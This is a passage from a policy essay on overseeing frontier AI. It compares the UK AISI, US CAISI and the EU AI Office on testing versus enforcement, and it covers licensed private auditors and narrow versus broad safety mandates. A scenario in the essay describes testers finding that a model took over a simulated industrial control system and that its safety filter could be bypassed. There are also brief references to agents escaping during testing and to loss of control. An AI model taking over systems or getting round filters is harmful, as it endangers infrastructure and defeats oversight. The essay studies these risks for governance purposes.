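A regulator can do a lot without testing every model itself, because it can make developers run the tests and fine them for false or incomplete answers. Forty specialists can read far more test reports than they could produce. They still need enough hands-on experience to notice a weak test before they can use their legal power to ask for a better one. The AI Office already has more powers than its staff can use, so its money should go first to its safety unit and test environments.

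## Whether the body that tests should also enforce

AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no power over any company, while the EU AI Office has extensive powers but a safety unit of just over 40 people. Combining skilled testers and legal powers in one organisation looks like an obvious remedy, and some British campaigners want Parliament to do it. Others, including a committee of MPs that reported in November 2026, want to keep the testers separate from whoever enforces the rules.

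A combined body tests models and can also order companies to act, even if different teams do the two jobs. In a separated system, the testers cannot give orders, and any regulator is a different organisation. The law can require the regulator to respond to the testers' findings or leave it free to ignore them.

### The case for keeping testers apart

The argument for separation has three premises:

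- Testers depend on developers to be open with them.
- Developers tell less to a body that can punish them.
- A body that helped to fix a model should not then judge whether the model is safe.

If all three are true, enforcement powers would make AISI less informed and less impartial. The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, took this view in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which advised against turning AISI into a regulator because that would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. The paper accepted that the UK might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI.

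Testers depend on developers being open with them, because much of the information they need is not written down. A developer's engineers know which version of a model will go on sale and which of their own tests gave odd results. A statute can require documents and access, as EU law does, but officials have to know what to ask for.

However, this dependence also compromises testers who have no enforcement powers. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. AISI has a similar reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Keeping it out of enforcement protects its access but doesn't make it independent of them.

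Developers may well tell less to a body that can punish them. Admitting a problem to AISI might delay a product, but admitting it to the European Commission could also lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company's lawyers will therefore probably review its answers to the Commission before they are sent.

There is little evidence that companies share less with testers who can punish them. The Centre for Future Generations raised this worry in 2024, before the EU could enforce anything. A blog post later reported that the AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. That fits the claim, but companies also withhold things from testers who can't punish them. Anthropic, for example, did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI. A good test would compare what one developer told AISI and the AI Office about the same model, but nobody has published such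 a comparison.

Separation keeps developers candid only if what they tell the testers doesn't reach the regulator. If AISI had to pass on everything, a careful company would be as guarded with it as with the regulator, but if AISI passed on nothing, its findings could not support enforcement.

American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a scheme run by NASA, which has no power over them, and the aviation regulator may not use those reports to penalise them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could let a regulator use information a developer had volunteered to delay a dangerous model, but not to fine the developer. The protection would be weaker than it is for pilots, because NASA removes names from the reports, and there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could easily guess which one had made an anonymous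 report. Delaying a flagship model might also cost its developer more than a fine.

A body that both helps developers fix vulnerabilities and judges their conduct would have a real conflict of interest. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Suppose AISI had also suggested a fix, and criminals got round it a month later. If AISI were the regulator too, it would have to decide whether the developer had been careless, and the developer could reply that it had followed AISI's advice.

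A combined body could reduce the conflict between advising companies and enforcing rules against them by reporting weaknesses and leaving the repairs to the company, or by giving the two jobs to different teams. Regulators in other industries answer companies' questions and still prosecute them, and there is no case yet of an AI tester going easy on a model it had helped to fix. Money may be a bigger problem than advice, because a body that could fine OpenAI would probably have to refuse gifts like the £5.6 million OpenAI gave to AISI's Alignment Project.

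### The case for one body

Supporters of a combined body rely on different premises:

- A finding matters only if someone has to act on it.
- There are too few good testers to staff two bodies.
- A legal right of access removes the need for goodwill.

A LabourList opinion article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025), called AISI "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because of its expertise. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed making AISI an independent regulator that would license frontier developers. In the US, Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) asked Congress to create a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data.

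As ControlAI correctly wrote, the government had already promised to move AISI from an advisory role to a statutory one, but a statutory body need not be a regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the January 2025 promise was to give AISI a legal basis in order to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

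Findings can matter even when no one is required to act on them. Developers have voluntarily fixed weaknesses that AISI showed them. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read a committee of MPs part of a letter from AISI, which warned that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI.

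The letter got the prime minister's attention, but it did not lead to a binding rule. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. A less interested prime minister could have ignored the letter. The premise would therefore be more accurate if it said that, without a duty to act, the effect of a finding depends on who is in office. That is a good reason to give some body a duty to act, though not necessarily the one that does the testing.

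Skilled testers are scarce. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, identified people who can test frontier models properly as the scarcest resource after access, and noted that such expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. A UK regulator with as many safety specialists as the EU has would need about 40, equivalent to two-fifths of AISI's technical staff, and some would probably come from AISI.

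A separate regulator could manage with fewer technical specialists if AISI did its testing. It would mostly need lawyers, investigators and enough specialists to question AISI's results. A combined body could also lose testers, because enforcement involves witness statements and appeals, and researchers who can earn more at a company may not want that work. The essay's advice on designing an oversight body begins with separating three functions, one of which is writing safety specifications, so it does not treat the shortage of specialists as a reason to do everything in one place.

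A historical example from Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, fits better with combining testing and enforcement. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled in October 2026 that Parliament's early child labour laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan was arguing that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, but the inspectors also combined the two roles, since they visited mills and could penalise the owners.

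A tester with a legal right of access depends less on goodwill, and it can have that right without also being the enforcer. Parliament could give AISI the right to test any model sold in the UK and leave a court or another regulator to penalise companies that refuse. That right would still not bind the White House, whose reported request in September 2026 was the reason for doubting British access.

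### Mythos, Fable and the duty to listen

Events in the US in June 2026 showed what can happen when testers are separate from enforcers and nobody has to act on their findings. The Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos and Fable. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the administration lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

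CAISI had apparently tested one of the models, and Chris Fall, who led the center, received a briefing on the technical capabilities, according to Transformer. But the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to Trump. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were involved, as were several business leaders and David Sacks, who had earlier been the administration's AI czar.

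Seven officials reportedly took part in discussions of the White House's first response to Mythos, and Fall was not one of them. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and secret advice may have mattered more than outsiders could see. Fall's briefing and meetings show that CAISI was not completely shut out. But nobody had to ask for its findings, answer them or publish reasons for disregarding them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the controls matched the danger when the department imposed or lifted them. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argued that export controls should not be a "black box" operating in parallel to AI governance.

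The episode is weaker evidence for combining testing and enforcement than it looks. The Commerce Department had both the testers and the power to restrict the models, but did not connect them. Moving testers into an organisation with enforcement powers may achieve little if senior officials can ignore them there too. The US lacked a procedure requiring decision-makers to obtain and respond to the test results.

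The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The secretary can refuse the recommendation but must give reasons. Ninety days would be far too long for a frontier model, but a law could set a deadline of a few days.

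Current American proposals don't go that far. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law, which would make the center harder for a hostile administration to abolish. CAISI would keep doing roughly what it does now, though the bill would also commission a study of whether it needs more authority. The FRONTIER Act would give the government more information about developers, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, criticized the bill for still letting the government act only on large events.

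AISI has had more influence than CAISI, though it has no more legal power. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. These connections have worked well, but a new prime minister could end them more easily than repeal a legal duty.

### The British debate

Two parliamentary committees gave opposite answers to this question within about nine weeks. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that the committee wanted a single independent oversight body with the power to write codes of practice and impose sanctions. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) wrote in *AI & Human Rights* that the body would test new systems before they reached the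 market and could withdraw risky ones. They warned that a regulator covering every sector could lack the specialist knowledge each one needs.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee preferred to separate testing from enforcement. Its inquiry began on 13 October and heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from AISI and senior officials. The committee, which has 11 members from three parties, published its report, HC 689, on 18 November.

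In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's "invaluable work" but says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and a company disagree about safety. Developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law, an association of technology lawyers, the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and each decides whether its own systems meet them.

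The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with the work split three ways. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence for those decisions, and a new regulator, distinct from AISI, would enforce the requirements. The regulator could:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
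- delay or prohibit the deployment of a model
- suspend a service whose risks the company can't control.

These powers would apply both while a company is developing a system and after its release. That would avoid the doubt about whether the EU's AI Act covers agents that escape during testing.

The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, mainly because they are democratically accountable. This is a good reason. A test might show that a model doubles a beginner's chance of completing one step toward a weapon, but not whether the public should accept that in return for the model's benefits. Voters can remove a minister who gets this wrong. But ministers can also change the limits to please a company or a trading partner, and the American episode shows how political such a decision can become. As a safeguard, the committee wants companies, the public and Parliament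 to know who set each limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

The report is less explicit about why the regulator should be separate from AISI. The committee attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both. A separate regulator would let AISI's staff keep their working relationships with developers. But the committee also wants statutory powers of access to models, and AISI's evidence would inform the limits that the regulator enforced, so developers would have some reason to be careful with AISI. The committee is in effect assuming that the separation would be enough to keep developers cooperating.

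The main British options differ in who would test and who could stop a release.

| Option | Who would test | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | AISI, by agreement | The developer |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | AISI and independent evaluators | A new regulator, enforcing limits that ministers set |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A new statutory body | The same body |
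| ControlAI | AISI | AISI, through licences |
| Tony Blair Institute | AISI | Possibly a new regulator, eventually |

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. In January 2025 the government said it would soon consult on legislation, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of that year. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government by describing its commitment to scientific research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026 Narayan told an MP that the government thought most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

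The incidents of summer 2026 put this position under pressure. In August Narayan said that the government could move toward stricter rules if voluntary testing no longer protected the public (McCann, 2026, *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*). In September he wrote to the committee's chair that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. But he told an audience at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He also argued that the UK lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. The copyright argument also does not apply to models that companies train abroad and sell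 in the UK.

Narayan's October statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), came closer to the committee's reasoning. He told MPs that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said he would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. In his speech that day, he asked companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control.

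Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies the effects of AI on society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and that it might apply to operators of essential services that suffer an attack but not to AI companies. The institute's *Safety first?* had earlier made the broader criticism that the UK and several other governments had set up safety institutes while choosing not to regulate advanced AI, and that voluntary model evaluation had become the safety institutes' dominant approach. Polo's objection that nobody has the power to enforce would apply equally to a government that kept AISI separate and one that made it the regulator.

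The government gave its clearest reason for caution when it rejected an emergency power to shut down malfunctioning AI models, which Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed in September. It said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported. This is a strong argument against expecting much from a British ban, but a much weaker one against a power to suspend a faulty service in British hospitals, where the harm would happen in the UK whatever people did abroad.

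After the first hearing, Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained that officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Governments conventionally reply to committee reports within two months, so ministers have until about 18 January 2027 to answer HC 689. Burnham's comments on 30 November are the nearest thing to a reply so far. Like the committee, he wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing risks, but he presented this as a goal for an international agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The committee had warned that seeking such an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

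### Three days before release

Suppose testers finish three days before a developer plans to release its model. In four of ten attempts, the model took over a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. The testers also found a way past the filter meant to block requests for such attacks. The developer replies that the simulation had no active defenders, so the result exaggerates the danger.

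Both positions have merit. With ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, and AISI's experience in July 2026 showed that testers can misconfigure their own tasks. But someone has to decide by Thursday whether to release the model, and the evidence won't be much better by then.

When a testing body that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation finds a flaw in a model's filter, it sends its findings to the developer and warns the government's cybersecurity experts. Within days, the developer might fix the filter and the testing body could check the repair. If the developer still wants to release the model, a minister can ask the chief executive to wait but can't order a delay. The testing body could publish its findings, but that might help attackers and would probably damage its access to the next model.

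The developer might well agree to wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But that delay was voluntary, and a competitor might choose differently. The main benefit to the public is the warning, which gives power station operators three days to prepare.

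Making the test compulsory would not by itself let the testing body stop a release. One proposed American framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that such a requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. In this case CAISI has finished in time, and the developer can still release the model on Thursday.

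When the tester advises a separate regulator, it sends the regulator its findings on Monday. The regulator's specialists didn't design the test, so they may notice weaknesses that its designers missed. They spend Tuesday questioning the testers and hearing the developer's objections. On Wednesday the regulator can order a short delay if the law allows one and ministers have already decided how much risk is too much.

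A separate regulator only adds another step unless ministers have set a limit in advance, the regulator can act quickly, and it has a duty to answer the testers. Without a limit, the regulator must ask ministers for one, and they have a day to settle a question they have avoided for years. If the regulator can act only after a full legal procedure, the model will be on sale long before the procedure ends. If it has no duty to answer the testers, it could do nothing about their findings.

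A regulator with its own testers could order the delay on Monday afternoon, because its staff understand the test and nobody has to explain it to another organisation. However, the officials judging the evidence would be colleagues of the people who produced it, so they may be slower to accept that a task was badly designed. The developer's lawyers would probably appeal on that point.

The larger uncertainty is whether a combined body would have had the result by Monday. A company that expects a penalty might hand over the model on the last day the law allows, with its filters on and no engineers to help the testers. The test might then finish after the release. EU law doesn't avoid this problem, since it requires no state test before release. The Commission's emergency power also depends on evidence of a breach, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has followed every rule.

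In this example, separation adds a delay of about two days, from Monday to Wednesday, and provides a second opinion. It may also lead to earlier and better access, though the evidence for that is weak. A legislature could recover most of the lost time by requiring testers to notify the regulator at once, setting the risk limits in advance, and giving the regulator 24 hours to either impose a short delay or publish its reasons for not doing so.

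## Letting private auditors test under state supervision

The regulator that British MPs proposed in November 2026 could demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims without having to employ the verifiers. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private auditor, licensed or recognised by the state, that checks such claims. Where a state relies on IVOs, its own staff spend less time testing models and more time supervising auditors. They decide who is fit to audit, judge whether the auditors' methods are good enough, and remove those who do poor work.

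State supervision of private auditors can be strict or loose. Licensing requires auditors to get permission before taking on work, which officials grant after judging their competence and methods. Designation is a mark of approval that auditors can apply for. A register may be little more than a list that auditors must join. The state can also choose each company's auditor and handle the payment.

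A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules, while an adequacy assessment checks whether those rules are good enough. A company whose rules require it to test its models for biological-weapons risks once a year would pass a compliance audit if it did so, even if its models were improving so fast that it ought to test every month.

### The American versions

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law in the US to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026). Neither California nor New York requires them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. These are mainly compliance audits, in which the auditor checks whether the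 developer is following the law and examines the internal controls meant to ensure that it does (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

California started with the auditors instead, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Hiring one is expressly voluntary for developers. AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Since California does not require frontier developers to have outside audits, the register may at first cover few frontier audits.

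An early version of SB 813 gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the enacted law, an audit is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit and does not decide the case. This better protects people harmed by a certified model, but gives developers much less reason to pay for a voluntary audit.

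The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, combined the two approaches. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would license IVOs, and large developers would have to retain one. Transformer reported that the draft stalled because it would have overridden state laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept.

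The sponsors introduced the audit provisions separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, described the act as part of the same framework. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, instead of CAISI's director, in charge of licensing. It also requires licensed verifiers only for developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Other large developers would need only a yearly compliance audit, and the auditor would not need a licence.

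LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and MLex reported on 10 September that it had not advanced. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it did pass, it would override new state requirements on frontier auditing, so Illinois' audits might never begin.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. An executive order in June had already promised voluntary assessments, and MLex noted criticism of the administration for keeping the details private.

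The table compares these versions. A dash marks an open cell.

| Version | Who may audit | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor sees | Who gets the report | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | The developer, two state offices and, in redacted form, the public | Fines of up to $1m, then $3m, for breaking the law |
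| California, SB 813 | IVOs that the state designates | The developer, if it wants an audit | Whatever the two sides agree | – | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
| California, AB 1405 | Registered auditors | The audited company | Whatever the two sides agree | The audited company | The auditor describes possible remedies |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed IVOs, for the largest developers | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | The developer, the Commerce Department and, in redacted form, the public | A compulsory reply, and in extreme cases an emergency order |
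| White House accord | An external auditor | – | – | – | No legal penalty |

### From the licence to the bad report

The FRONTIER Act has the strictest entry requirements. An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would get developers to correct problems, how it would keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. The department could grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

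AB 1405 requires much less. An auditor must list its certifications, describe itself in up to 500 words, explain which standards it uses and give a basis for any claims about accuracy. The state must publish a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules can skip several of the law's other requirements, so accounting firms can enter the market more easily than a small non-profit of AI specialists can.

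In all the laws and bills, the audited company pays for the audit, so legislators have tried to limit the payment's influence on the findings. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, Illinois forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. SB 813 also bars fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work, and from assigning staff who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law bans job talks only while the audit is under way.

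Auditors in Illinois will have a right to unredacted material, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The FRONTIER Act would add a right of access to staff and systems. In the Act's compliance audits, developers could ban note-taking and copying, or require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises. Any security rules for licensed verifiers would have to be narrow, and verifiers would have to describe every material limit on their access in their reports. California gives auditors no right of access, but AB 1405 requires them to list the gaps in their evidence, which helps customers judge how far to rely on a clean report.

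Who receives the audit report affects whether anyone acts on it. Under AB 1405, it goes to the company, which may ignore it. In Illinois, according to Carahsoft, a software reseller, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The report includes recommendations as well as findings on compliance, according to DLA Piper (2026).

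The FRONTIER Act sets out the next steps in more detail. Suppose a verifier finds that a developer lets its agents attack simulated networks without anyone watching the runs live, as AISI did in July 2026. The verifier's report goes to the department and the developer on the same day, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to write an opinion on whether the plan is enough. By day 30 the developer must give the department the main findings and the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

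If the developer promises live monitoring next year and the verifier thinks that is too late, the department will know about the disagreement within a month. But the bill penalizes refusing access or failing to reply, not rejecting a verifier's advice. Transformer found the same gap in the earlier draft. The department could require some corrections through its rules. It could also suspend a model by emergency order, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

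Fines under the bill could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the Illinois limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small compared with the EU's maximum, which is at least €15 million. Illinois may put more pressure on companies through publicity, since its emergency agency can publish a list of large developers that comply.

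### Scale, speed and cost

One argument for private auditors is that few governments have enough staff to do the work. AISI's tests show what a model can do, but they reveal little about whether a company's staff follow its security rules or how the company uses unreleased models internally. Checking these things takes interviews, records and regular visits. The FRONTIER Act would require reports at least every six months, more often if the verifier thought the risks required it, and a further report within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier conclusion. The staffing argument is weaker for testing the models themselves, because few companies would meet the bill's revenue and spending thresholds.

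Private auditors could also adapt faster than a statute. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praised the bill for licensing competing organisations that can improve their methods, instead of fixing one method in law. This helps when test suites become outdated within a year or two. But the first assessments could be 18 months or more away, because the department would have 180 days to write its rules and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. California's register will not exist until 2029.

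Developers would pay for the audits, which would spare taxpayers most of the cost, but taxpayers would still pay for supervision. According to a news report on ArcaMax, the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI on top of licence fees, and the center's authority would have ended after three years. Some of that money would have paid for CAISI's own research and testing, but the amount suggests that the sponsors thought a well-funded state body would still be needed alongside private audits.

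OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California laws, but others in the industry are less keen. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". MLex reported that BSA, a software trade group, thinks California is moving before the necessary standards exist. BSA has a point, because Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but the nearest American guidance on testing frontier models, CAISI's AI 800-2, was still a draft in late November 2026. This matters least for compliance audits, because checking whether a company kept its own promises doesn't require agreement on the best test.

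### Auditors who want the next contract

Rules on fees don't stop an auditor from wanting the client's next contract. If several licensed verifiers use different methods, a developer can also look for the most lenient one. Competition among verifiers, which Fathom praises, makes this easier.

The bill would require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find. But disasters are rare, so they are a poor way to find careless verifiers. If a badly run developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, its lenient verifier has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The department would have to check verifiers' work to find the lenient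 ones.

Lawsuits would do little to keep licensed verifiers careful, because the FRONTIER Act makes them immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The exception is death or serious injury that a victim can prove resulted from wilful misconduct. Without this immunity, a small non-profit might refuse the work, since it could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But people harmed by a careless verifier could not sue it, so it would have little to lose except its licence.

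A different remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign one to each audit. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the auditors. The proposal compares this system to the auditing of company accounts, but it goes further, because American companies choose their own accountants from firms that an independent board oversees.

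A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that assigning auditors to companies can work. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied auditors who measure pollution from factories. Some auditors continued as usual, chosen and paid by the factory. For the others, the researchers assigned factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had a sample of readings taken again. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate.

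The clearinghouse's main weakness is that companies would opt in. Careful developers would gain credibility from an auditor they didn't pick, but careless ones would have an incentive to keep choosing their own. A law like Illinois' could fix this by requiring companies to use the clearinghouse. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing all the work themselves. But the clearinghouse would face the same political pressure. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days, and it could presumably influence who assigns the auditors too.

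### Secrets and the state's own judgement

Some weapons tests need secret knowledge, which is the best argument for testers inside government and also an objection to private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract to specialists, but officials are unlikely to share their most sensitive intelligence with several competing firms.

A government could instead divide the work, much as Stein and colleagues recommended. State testers could run the weapons tests, while private verifiers checked whether the company had acted on the results, kept its model weights secure and followed its own rules. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which CAISI still evaluates American and foreign systems itself and also analyses the private auditors' reports.

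A state that delegates too much testing to private auditors may lose the ability to judge their work. To license a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to find its methods adequate, and they would have to revoke the licence later if technology had made those methods obsolete. Only people who could design such tests themselves can do this well, and verifiers would want to hire the same people. The June draft tried to address this problem by letting CAISI pay critical technical experts more.

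The bill would also leave private firms to decide whether a model is safe enough by judging whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a very political question. The British committee would leave that kind of judgement to ministers. The department could narrow the verifiers' discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but unless it also set limits on risk, two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

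Regular checks on a sample of audits would address the loss of expertise and the leniency of auditors. The FRONTIER Act would let the department order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but a licensed verifier would carry it out. If the state's own staff repeated some of the tests, the state would learn more about the auditors and its testers would stay in practice. This would take far fewer people than testing everything. CAISI could probably do it for a handful of developers with a modest increase in staff, as long as its testers were not busy processing licence applications.

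## Frontier risks only, or harms across society

Auditors and testers look for the harms they are asked to look for. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would look for catastrophes that each arise from a single incident. If an AI tool helped criminals steal £1,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds, the total loss would pass the bill's $1 billion threshold, but none of the frauds would count as a catastrophe.

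Founders of a state AI safety body choose between a narrow and a broad mandate. A narrow mandate covers severe risks from the most capable models, such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways that people can't correct or stop. A broad mandate also covers harms from AI use across society, including bias, fraud, deepfakes, damage to mental health, worse working conditions and breaches of rights, even when the model involved is small or old.

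A narrow mandate therefore sets two limits, one on how severe the harm is and one on how capable the model is. A body can adopt either limit alone, and the UK has nearly done so.

### What the UK removed in 2025

In 2023, the UK originally planned for its institute to evaluate societal harms, such as biased answers, as well as dangerous capabilities. Peter Kyle's announcement in Munich in February 2025 ended that plan. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

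Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the change to the institute matched what the public expected of such a body. He added that other parts of his department were already dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

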